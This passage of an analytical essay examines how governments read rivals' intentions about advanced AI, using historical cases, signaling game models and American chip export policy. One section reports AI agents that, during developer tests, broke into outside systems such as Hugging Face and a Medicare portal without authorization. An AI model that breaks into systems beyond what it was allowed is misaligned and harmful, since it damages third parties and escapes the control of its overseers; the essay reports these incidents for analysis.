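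The British government received similar warnings from an arms manufacturer before 1914. H. H. Mulliner was managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which had invested heavily in a plant for naval guns and mountings but received few orders from the Admiralty. From 1906 he told British officials that Krupp, a privately owned German manufacturer, was greatly expanding its capacity to make the same equipment. Mountings for heavy guns took a long time to build and could delay a battleship. If Mulliner was right, Germany could finish its ships sooner than the timetable in its naval laws implied.

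The Admiralty did little about this until the winter of 1908–1909, when it learned that Germany had promised contracts for two dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship armed mainly with heavy guns, before the Reichstag had voted the money. In March 1909 ministers heard Mulliner in person, and the government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, by the spring of 1912. It proposed to build four ships at once and four more if necessary, then ordered all eight after a public campaign for them.

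At the end of March 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts. Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, had said that he placed two contracts early to stop private shipyards from colluding to raise prices. German officials had also said, correctly, that the navy would not have 13 until late 1912. British ministers did not believe them, and had taken a private manufacturer's new workshops and an arrangement with private shipyards as signs of a secret government plan to build faster.

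Mulliner's part in this is easy to exaggerate. Officials had ignored him for more than two years, and the early contracts probably alarmed them more than he did. His warning also had some basis, because Krupp had expanded. The error was assuming that Germany would use all its new capacity to build battleships as fast as it could. Analysts who assume that every new data center will train a frontier model make the same error today.

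The scare shows that governments were already looking for signs of a rival's plans in private industry, and taking advice from businessmen with an interest in the answer. Governments now depend more on such advice. The Admiralty employed its own ship designers and gunnery experts, who could judge what Mulliner told them, whereas the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that sell it. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI reduce this dependence, though mainly for questions about capability. Companies also have opposing interests, so officials who hear from both sides at least know that the industry disagrees. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, has argued that American restrictions mainly help Chinese chipmakers, while developers that compete with Chinese models have asked for tighter restrictions.

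### When nobody gave the order

In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had entered outside systems without authorization. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Developers' agents also entered an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

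Nobody has shown that a government ordered any of this. In the Anthropic case, the California court listed as undisputed facts that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when the models act with little or no human supervision. An agent told by its developer to pass a test may pursue that goal by breaking into another computer, a method the developer did not choose.

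A foreign government that detected such an intrusion would at first know only that someone had entered its system from an American company's servers. Suppose it had estimated a 2 percent chance of a deliberate American operation of this kind in a given month, and a 0.1 percent chance that a company's agent would do the same by accident. If it ignored other explanations, it would conclude that the intrusion was about 95 percent likely to be deliberate. If accidents became as common as deliberate operations, that probability would fall to 50 percent.

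The incidents of 2026 should therefore make governments slower to conclude that a rival government ordered the next intrusion. But they also give a government that did order one a better excuse. Before autonomous agents existed, "our software did it by itself" was not believable. Now it is sometimes true, and a victim may have no way to check.

The choice of targets is weak evidence that Washington did not plan the intrusions, since it is hard to think of an American plan that would require breaking into Hugging Face, an ally's health insurance portal and Washington's own websites. The variety suggests that the agents went wherever their tasks took them. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, or if the intrusion had taken place during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials could have attributed a plausible motive to Washington, and they would have had little time to wait for the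 developer's explanation.

Mueller discusses attribution as a problem of deterrence. A state that believes it can attack a rival's AI program covertly is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. He adds that AI companies might attack each other. Autonomous agents add to the difficulty because investigators can trace an intrusion to the right company, and even the right model, and still not know whether any person decided on it.

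Even a government that accepts that an incident was accidental will learn from it that the models can break into defended systems and that their developer could not contain them. Both facts give the government reasons to prepare, though neither is about American intentions, and Washington could interpret those preparations as hostile. The government could also hold Washington responsible for failing to supervise its companies without accusing it of an attack.

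Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped, and declined to treat their violations of the laws of war as American acts. By that standard, a contract with the Pentagon would not make everything a developer does an act of the government. But officials guessing a rival's intentions do not need proof that would satisfy a court.

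### Jameson's column

Governments faced a similar problem in southern Africa in 1895. On December 29, Leander Starr Jameson led about 500 mounted men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic with enormous gold deposits. Jameson was an administrator for the British South Africa Company, which governed and policed what is now Zimbabwe under a royal charter. He expected to support a rising by foreign residents of Johannesburg, most of them British, but it failed to develop. Boer forces surrounded his column, and he surrendered on January 2.

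The Transvaal and its friends had to decide whether London had sent Jameson. The company's managing director, Cecil Rhodes, was also prime minister of the British Cape Colony. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, condemned the raid and had Jameson ordered to turn back, but Jameson ignored the order. Germany told its ambassador to ask whether the British government approved of the raid, and to break off relations if it did. Britain said it did not. On January 3 Kaiser Wilhelm II nevertheless sent President Paul Kruger a telegram congratulating him on repelling the armed bands without help from friendly powers. The telegram caused outrage in Britain.

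In the Jameson Raid, the British South Africa Company acted beyond its government's orders, and Jameson acted beyond the company's, since his fellow conspirators had telegraphed him to wait. The company also had commercial reasons to want a friendlier government in the Transvaal, because Rhodes and several of his associates owned gold mines there. The problem of private actors whose deeds look like state policy is therefore older than AI. Chartered companies were arguably a harder case than today's AI developers because they had their own troops.

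A parliamentary committee cleared Chamberlain of complicity in the raid in 1897, although the company's side withheld some relevant telegrams. Historians have since established that he knew about plans for a rising and had transferred to the company the strip of borderland from which Jameson set out. Shortly before the raid, during a dispute with the United States over Venezuela, he had advised that the rising should either happen at once or wait for a year or more. Most historians do not think Chamberlain ordered Jameson to ride when he did.

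The absence of an order from London for the Jameson Raid did not reassure Kruger's government, which bought large quantities of modern rifles and artillery from European manufacturers. Britain went to war with the Transvaal in October 1899, and the Boer leader Jan Smuts later called the raid the real declaration of war. Anyone who had asked only whether London ordered the raid would probably have received a truthful no, and could have wrongly concluded that London did not want control of the Transvaal. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that, because Washington did not order its companies to build AGI, it has no plans to use what they build.

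London could also show that Jameson had acted without its authority. It put him on trial and sent him to prison, and it placed an imperial officer in charge of the company's armed forces. A government can likewise punish a developer or impose rules on it after an incident, but it may learn of the incident too late to prevent rivals from misreading its intentions. Jameson's column was defeated after four days, and London disowned it while it was still riding. By its own account, OpenAI established only about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its agents were probably responsible.

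Developers can log what their agents do and the messages they exchange, so an investigator with full access could reconstruct an intrusion in far more detail than the committee of 1897 could reconstruct the raid. But the company owns those logs, just as Rhodes's side held the telegrams, and a rival government would have to trust that it had seen all of them.

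## How long an aim lasts and whether it shows itself in time

The fourth condition behind the older methods is that an aim lasts long enough for a rival to read it and respond. Even if Chinese investigators had read every log and correctly concluded that Washington had no wish to dominate China with AI, they would still need to know how long that would stay true. With AI, this condition can fail in two ways. A government's aims may change before its rival has acted on its reading of them, or they may stay the same but become visible only when it is too late to respond.

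### Trusting a state that may change

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the type shift problem. A state's type here is how much it would want to use an overwhelming lead in AI against its rivals. The standard models of signaling treat type as fixed, but leaders are replaced or change their minds, as Rosato also stresses. Rivals may expect a state to become more inclined to use its lead against them as a decisive lead comes within reach, because no official has ever held that much power and nobody knows how one would behave.

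Their appendix models this as a game with three steps. State A, which is on course for a decisive lead, first promises restraint and would suffer a loss if it broke the promise. State B then either attacks to stop A's program or waits. If B waits, A obtains the lead and decides whether to use it against B. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B waits and A uses its lead against it, B loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. If B waits and A keeps its promise, B loses nothing.

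Let *d* be the probability that a state that was restrained when it made the promise has turned aggressive by the time it has the lead. B expects to lose *dV* by waiting and *c* by attacking, so it waits only if:

*d* ≤ *c*/*V*

If B would lose 10 from a war and 50 from being dominated, it waits as long as *d* is no more than 0.2. If B expects domination to end it as a state, and puts that loss at 200, the limit falls to 0.05. The worse the outcome B fears, the smaller the chance of a change it can accept, even when it is sure that A is peaceful today.

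This result holds only if a state that turns aggressive then uses its lead. If the penalty for breaking the promise outweighed anything even an aggressive state could gain from dominance, a change of aims would not harm B. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties such as a damaged reputation could be that large. B also decides only once in the game. A real government could wait a year and look again, unless it feared that its rival would gain the lead before then.

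### How quickly a correct reading goes out of date

A simple model shows how much the rate of change matters. Its numbers are invented. A rival is either peaceful or hostile, and its aims flip from one to the other with probability *s* each year. An observer is now confident to degree *p* that the rival is peaceful. A year later, the rival is peaceful if it was peaceful and did not flip, or if it was hostile and did, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*. Over *t* years, with no new evidence, this becomes:

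confidence after *t* years = 0.5 + (*p* − 0.5)(1 − 2*s*)ᵗ

An observer who starts with a confidence of 0.9 is down to 0.74 after five years if *s* is 0.05, and to 0.53 if *s* is 0.2. At the higher rate, confidence falls to 0.74 in one year.

Suspicion fades in the same way. An observer who starts out 90 percent sure that a rival is hostile should be only 74 percent sure after five years at the lower rate. Old evidence of hostility therefore goes out of date as quickly as old evidence of good will, unless hostile aims last longer than peaceful ones. Patell and Guest's remark about power suggests that they might. If a peaceful state had a 20 percent chance of turning hostile each year, and a hostile one had a 5 percent chance of turning peaceful, confidence that a rival is peaceful would fall from 90 percent to 37 percent in five years.

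The two models can be combined. Suppose B is certain that A is peaceful today and will wait while the chance that A has changed is at most 0.2. If *s* is 0.05, that chance passes 0.2 during the fifth year, and if *s* is 0.2, it reaches 0.2 after one year. Neither period is long enough for a government that expects a rival to need a decade to reach AGI.

New evidence can restore confidence. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy partly because regular contact gives a rival repeated evidence that aims have not shifted. But to get back from 0.74 to 0.9 each year, an observer would need evidence about three times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from a hostile one. Either kind of rival can easily give diplomatic assurances, and data centers look much the same under either aim. An observer of AI may therefore lose confidence faster than the available evidence can rebuild it.

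### Four years of American chip rules

American policy on chip exports to China shows how often a government's plans can change. The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it extended the rules to less powerful chips and more kinds of equipment. It also required licenses for exports to a total of 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties. In December 2024 it added the specialized memory that AI chips use to the restrictions.

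In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

Policy on individual chips changed faster still. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such sales.

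In November 2026, by contrast, the department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips in data centers outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license for any data center that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips a foreign data center already has, if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

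The department had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department's announcement credited the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. The new rule also loosened some controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. But the new rule also introduced a license requirement for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers. Sacks had earlier defended chip sales to that country as part of winning the AI race.

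American leaders may have kept the same ultimate aim through these reversals. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. The motive of keeping the United States ahead was fairly stable, but the intention changed from withholding chips to selling them.

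Some of the changes may also have been bargaining. A government that loosens controls in exchange for revenue or a trade deal can tighten them again without changing its aim. Whether or not the changes were bargaining, the rules of early 2026 would have misled a Chinese planner trying to estimate how much American computing power would be available in 2027.

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if he meant it, his assurance covered 26 months at most, because the American constitution requires him to leave office in January 2029.

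### Trump on guardrails

Trump's public position on AI safeguards changed several times between September and November 2026. In September he told an audience by phone that fears of AI taking over were a hoax (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). Two weeks later he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

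In November, after his party had lost the midterm elections, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, and he said "I don't mind guardrails". *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but not to rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. In Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also told the assembled leaders that they had to be very careful with the technology's bad elements (*'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

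The last two positions are consistent, since a president can accept domestic safeguards and still refuse international ones. Throughout these months he also insisted that the United States must stay ahead of China. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that this aim was firm and that his views on safeguards depended on the audience and the election results. He gave up little by making these statements, so each is only weak evidence of his plans, and the shifts between them are only weak evidence that his plans changed.

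His November position also depended on his belief, which he stated to CBS, that China has no guardrails, though China has registration rules for AI services. If American willingness to accept safeguards depends on what the president thinks China does, a single intelligence briefing could change it, and Chinese observers would have no way to see why.

### Battleships and model releases

Changes in technology can also make a plan outdated. Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in about 14 months in 1905 and 1906, which was exceptionally fast. Germany took more than two years to build its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, and longer for several later ships. A rival that saw workers lay a keel had that long to order its own ship before the first was finished. In early 2026, the best open-weight AI models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A lead in models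 can therefore shrink before a legislature finishes debating a response.

AI technology changes quickly, but a government's wish to lead in it can outlast a dozen models, and chip factories and power stations still take years to build. Rapid technical change affects conditional plans more. A government that intends to build AGI only if its rival is close has to reconsider whenever a new model changes its estimate of how close the rival is. The same plan can then lead to restraint in March and an all-out effort in July, which an observer could easily mistake for a change of aim.

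### Germany's aims in September 1914

War aims in the past were sometimes just as fluid and even better hidden. On September 9, 1914, five weeks after Germany entered the war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg approved a list of aims now known as the September Program. His aide Kurt Riezler had drafted it while German armies were advancing on Paris. The aims were to weaken France so much that it could not recover as a great power, turn Belgium into a vassal state, and push Russia back from the German border. Much of Europe would join a customs union under German economic leadership. Bethmann Hollweg had wanted the list for a quick peace, but within days the German army was retreating from the Marne and such a peace was out of reach.

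The document became widely known only in 1961, when the historian Fritz Fischer made it central to his book *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (*Germany's Aims in the First World War*). Fischer saw it as evidence of ambitions that German leaders had held before the war. Critics, among them Gerhard Ritter, considered it a provisional paper that reflected the victories of August. If the critics are right, nobody had yet formed those aims in July 1914, so even a perfect spy in Berlin could not have discovered them. If Fischer is right, the ambitions existed, but the most important document about them did not become widely known for almost half a century.

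German aims kept changing. In July 1917 the Reichstag voted for a peace without forced annexations, but in March 1918 it approved the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which stripped Russia of Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. That reversal took eight months, about as long as Washington took to move from restricting the H20 to permitting the H200. Even before AI, then, states did not always have lasting aims that a patient observer could discover.

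However, Germany's enemies could tell they were in danger without the September Program. German troops had entered Brussels on August 20, and the French government had left Paris for Bordeaux on September 2. France and Britain did not know what Germany would demand after a victory, but they could see what it was doing and could still fight back. Uncertainty about a rival's final aims is less dangerous when others can see its actions in time to resist.

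### What the occupation of Prague revealed

Adolf Hitler's expansion from 1936 to 1939 shows how territorial aims can become clear in steps. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, which was already German. In 1938 he annexed Austria and then the Sudetenland, both mostly German-speaking. A government that wanted only to unite German speakers could have done all of this, and so could one that wanted to dominate Europe. But on March 15, 1939, German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where about seven million Czechs lived.

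The aim of uniting German speakers could not explain the occupation of Prague. Suppose that a leader with only that aim would have occupied the city with probability 0.05, and one who wanted to dominate Europe with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 16, and an observer who had thought the two aims equally likely would now give the wider one a probability of 0.94. Two days after the occupation, Neville Chamberlain asked in a speech in Birmingham whether Germany was moving toward an attempt to dominate the world by force. Britain promised on March 31 to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence, and introduced conscription that spring.

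By the time this became clear, Czechoslovakia had lost the Sudetenland and its border fortifications, and Germany had the Skoda arms works and the Czechoslovak army's equipment. But Britain had more than five months to prepare before the war began, and both Britain and France were still strong enough to fight. The sequence revealed Germany's aims in time for them to respond because each step gave Germany only part of what it wanted.

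### A decisive lead without earlier steps

Rivals might get no such warning with advanced AI. A company could train more and more capable models as ordinary commercial work, without revealing anything about what its government intends. If one of those models gave the government a decisive advantage, the government might take no clearly hostile step comparable to Prague until it used that advantage to seek dominance, when rivals could no longer resist.

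This argument depends on the advantage arriving suddenly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes this by defining AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. In the basic version of its model, two countries each choose once between a normal program and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI. In the model, countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of going faster.

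Each country in this game chooses without knowing what the other has done, so it has no earlier steps to observe. These assumptions are meant to keep the model simple and are not evidence that AGI will arrive in this way. The country that comes second even gains something in the model, because it can adopt the technology once the other has developed it. Patell and Guest give a reason to expect a sudden lead: better AI may speed up the development of still better AI and turn a small lead into a large one. But they also think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible.

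In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues against the possibility of a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, largely on practical grounds. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Even against a perfect missile shield, a country could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling it into a port. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade.

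Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a state fighting for its survival probably would. If this is right, a country that misread its rival's aims until the rival had AGI could still defend its most important interests.

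Fearon also expects delays between an AGI's ideas and their military use. Even with a brilliant design, a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and many decisions by people who disagree with one another. Rivals could observe much of this work, so the steps that seemed to be missing might reappear after AGI arrived, when a state tried to turn it into military power. Cyber operations are a likely exception because they need few factories. Fearon concedes that a large one-sided advantage in disabling an enemy's military networks could greatly strengthen an attacker, at least for a while.

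Fearon's argument also gives little reassurance to the many states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and it applies better to vital interests than to marginal ones. He thinks that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, doubt that either side will be ahead for long enough to exploit its position. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at close to the same time, and point to how quickly DeepSeek caught up despite American export controls. Even a state with a temporary lead would not know its size or how long it would last, which would make a sudden bid for dominance riskier. The present lag of some months between released American and Chinese models is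 consistent with their view, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI began to accelerate its own development.

Both replies imply a smaller *V* in Patell and Guest's condition. If nuclear weapons protect B from the worst consequences of A's lead, or if the lead will soon disappear, B can tolerate a greater risk that A's aims will change. With *c* at 10 and *V* at 12, B would wait even if it thought A was 80 percent likely to turn aggressive. But B will act on its leaders' estimate of *V*.

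### Attacking on a wrong reading

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues examines what could happen if leaders believed that *V* was very large. He thinks the most relevant path to war is preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop or slow a rival's progress toward advanced AI. The attacker could target things such as data centers, chip factories, power lines, AI models and the people who build them. The methods range from missile strikes to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination.

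Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off its oil that summer, and Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years. They judged that waiting would be worse than fighting a much stronger enemy. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel a similar desperation.

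In Patell and Guest's game, such an attack can be rational even when B thinks A would probably have left it alone. With *c* at 10 and *V* at 50, B attacks if it sees a 25 percent chance that A will turn aggressive. A lower *c* reduces that threshold. If B could stop the program by sabotage with *c* at only 1, it would attack whenever it put the chance above 2 percent.

Mueller considers large wars between great powers the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is obvious. He worries more about small or covert attacks, which look safer to the attacker but could still escalate. Leaders may also have no interest in attacking. China could let American companies reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage, and try to put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to copy. If the American government mistook this spying for preparation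 for sabotage, it could respond to an attack China had not planned.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself because it drives an all-out race. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working. An attacker would then gain less by striking early, and American leaders would have less reason to act on their first suspicion rather than wait for better evidence.

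Waiting may also be worthwhile because leaders change. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought both countries would probably have new leaders before it arrived. On that timetable, a government that attacked because of what Trump or Xi wanted would be going to war over aims their successors might not share.

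## Which acts could prove an intention about AI

A government that fears a preventive attack has good reason to prove that it means no harm. The US Navy offered one kind of proof in November 1924, when it sank its own battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete. The ship exceeded the fleet limit that the United States had accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 with Britain, Japan and two other powers. Once the ship was sunk, American leaders could not use it even if their intentions changed. The fifth condition behind the older methods, that honest signals are hard to fake, depends on acts like this, and states have few equivalents in AI.

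### When a cost carries information

A signal that requires a sacrifice is informative about a state's intentions only if a benign state would send it and a hostile one would not. This requirement is known as the separating condition. To meet it, the benign state must gain more from being believed than it gives up by sending the signal, and the hostile state must gain less than it gives up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a benign state and 20 to a hostile one, which could use its rival's trust to prepare an attack. By scrapping a battleship, the benign state might lose 5, because it has little use for the ship, and the hostile state might lose 30, because it needs the ship to attack. Only the benign state would scrap it, so a rival that saw the ship scrapped would know the state was benign.

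Now suppose the signal is to destroy a large stock of AI chips. A hostile state might lose 50 by doing this, and a benign state would lose all the commercial work the chips could have done, worth perhaps 40. Both would keep their chips, so the rival would learn nothing. This happens because a state cannot give up the military use of a general-purpose chip and keep the civilian one, a problem Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability.

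Signals that require little sacrifice also fail to prove an intention, because a hostile state can send them as easily as a benign one. To distinguish the two, a signal about AI would have to take away something that mainly a hostile state wants.

### Four ways to pay

James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and the political scientist Kai Quek later extended the list to four. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterward. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, first applied all four to AI at length in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

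| Signal | When the sender pays | Territorial-era example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Britain's public promise in March 1939 to support Poland | A public commitment to test AI models |
| **Sunk cost** | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| **Installment cost** | Over time, whatever it does later | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Continuing to account for the use of chips in data centers |
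| **Reducible cost** | At once, but later actions can offset it | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

One act can combine several kinds of signal. Mobilizing troops costs money immediately, but it also puts the army in a better position to win, which changes what the government will want to do next. Patell and Guest therefore count it partly as a sunk cost and partly as tying hands.

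The territorial examples mostly show that a state is willing to fight. Britain wanted Hitler to believe it would stand by Poland. He invaded anyway, and Britain declared war two days later, so even an honest signal can fail to convince. A state that is ahead in AI must instead show that it will hold back, and CSET's AI examples only partly help with that. A government that builds testing facilities shows that it wants reliable AI, but an aggressive government wants reliable weapons too. Chip accounting is more promising because it would make a secret military program harder to run, but a benign government might still refuse it to protect ordinary military secrets.

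### Claude's delay and a withdrawn pledge

CSET also examined signals from companies. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but released it only in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. CSET treated the forgone revenue as an installment cost and thought the delay made Anthropic's stated concern for safety more credible. It was more critical of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her about the report shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

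The delay is less conclusive than CSET suggests. A signal is evidence only of what the sender was willing to lose, and in 2022 nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did. A young company with little computing power might also have waited for ordinary business reasons. Most outsiders learned how long Anthropic had waited only after the delay was over, when the company explained it in March 2023.

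In September 2023 Anthropic tied its hands more explicitly by committing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

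This shows how little the pledge bound Anthropic, which had written the policy itself and could rewrite it if it was willing to face public criticism. Anthropic may still have meant the pledge in 2023 and later concluded that pausing alone would only let less careful companies overtake it.

The new policy took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Within a week, the company gave up one commitment that had become burdensome and kept two others by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which caused it heavy losses. Before that week, a foreign analyst would have had little basis for predicting which commitments would last. The refusal is the better evidence of what the company wanted because of those losses, though refusing may also have won it some customers and recruits. Neither decision is evidence of what the American government wanted.

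### What companies would do anyway

Much of what looks like restraint in AI is also profitable. A developer that tests its models thoroughly avoids lawsuits and attracts cautious business customers. Suppose it spends $100 million on testing and would have spent $90 million for those reasons alone. Only the other $10 million is evidence of unusual concern for safety, but an outsider sees only the total. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting models to follow their written specifications. Developers and governments want that research in any case, so funding it is weak evidence of a government's intentions unless the government also publicly promises restraint.

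A company could publish a model's parameters even if it, or its government, wanted a monopoly on the technology. Open release wins users, attracts free improvements from outside programmers and undercuts competitors that charge for access. A company short of chips may prefer to let customers run the model on their own machines. A slow launch is also ambiguous, since the company may be worried about misuse, fixing faults or waiting for a new data center.

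CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. A ministry in Beijing might see an American company's six-month delay as a serious sacrifice of national advantage, while the company's managers see only one missed sales season. The ministry would then credit the company with more restraint than it had shown.

The naval treaty of 1922 had the same weakness. Voters and finance ministers in the United States, Britain and Japan wanted to spend less on battleships after the First World War, so all three governments had reasons to scrap ships besides reassuring each other. Japan signed the treaty but invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the treaty system at the end of 1936, so its signature was not proof of lasting peaceful aims. Japan's rivals still benefited from the treaty, because replacing scrapped ships takes years. By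 contrast, when a developer tests a model carefully and releases it late, its government can still use everything the model can do.

Acts with no commercial return would be more informative, such as turning away a profitable military contract or letting a rival's inspectors see what particular chips are running. The lack of commercial return also makes these acts rare.

### Promises made before a decisive lead

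A state that would suffer serious harm by breaking a promise today may be able to break it with little harm to itself once AI has made it far more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It can arise even if the state's aims stay the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how large a sacrifice a signal would have to involve. An aggressive state values the hostile use of a decisive lead at 100 and has a one-half chance of getting one, so the opportunity is worth 50 to it before it knows the outcome. If keeping that opportunity required a sacrifice up front, only one greater than 50 would deter the state.

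This calculation leaves out the attack that the state hopes to avoid. In the game in Patell and Guest's appendix, the rival attacks if the signal does not persuade it. If an attack would reduce the state's payoff by 10, an aggressive state would give up as much as 60 in advance, 50 for the opportunity and 10 to avoid the attack. A restrained state would give up at most 10, because it has no wish to use the lead against anyone. The aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that the restrained state would accept. Patell and Guest prove more generally that if a state is certain to get the lead, sunk and installment costs cannot separate the two types at all.

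A penalty that applies only if the state abuses its lead has to reach the full 100, not 50, because the state decides whether to abuse the lead after gaining it, when the original odds no longer matter. Both types would accept such a penalty, since neither would then plan to incur it, so accepting it would not reveal the state's type. But the penalty would change what an aggressive state planned to do, so the rival could be fairly confident of the state's intention without knowing its motive.

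Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the penalty does separate the types. An aggressive state might fear that if it left its lead unused, its rival could later catch up and threaten it. If it feared that more than an immediate war, and the penalty were at least 110 in this example, it would refuse to promise restraint and so reveal that it is aggressive.

The power shift can reduce a penalty before it is imposed. Suppose the state agrees to forfeit assets that are worth 120 to it today. If AI then makes it so rich that it cares only half as much about those assets, the penalty falls to 60 and abuse is worthwhile again. Damage to a government's reputation may shrink too. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China and gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

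Patell and Guest therefore also consider placing valuable assets with a third party, which would confiscate them if the United States broke its word. In one version, the United States would put a large number of American AI chips in a country it does not control, and American users would keep using them remotely. This would be a reducible cost, since the United States would lose little if it kept its promise. However, nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back. Patell and Guest present this as speculation, well outside what Washington would now consider.

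They also discuss penalties that take effect automatically, and cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognize them, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on governments being willing to carry it out.

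### Taking the option away

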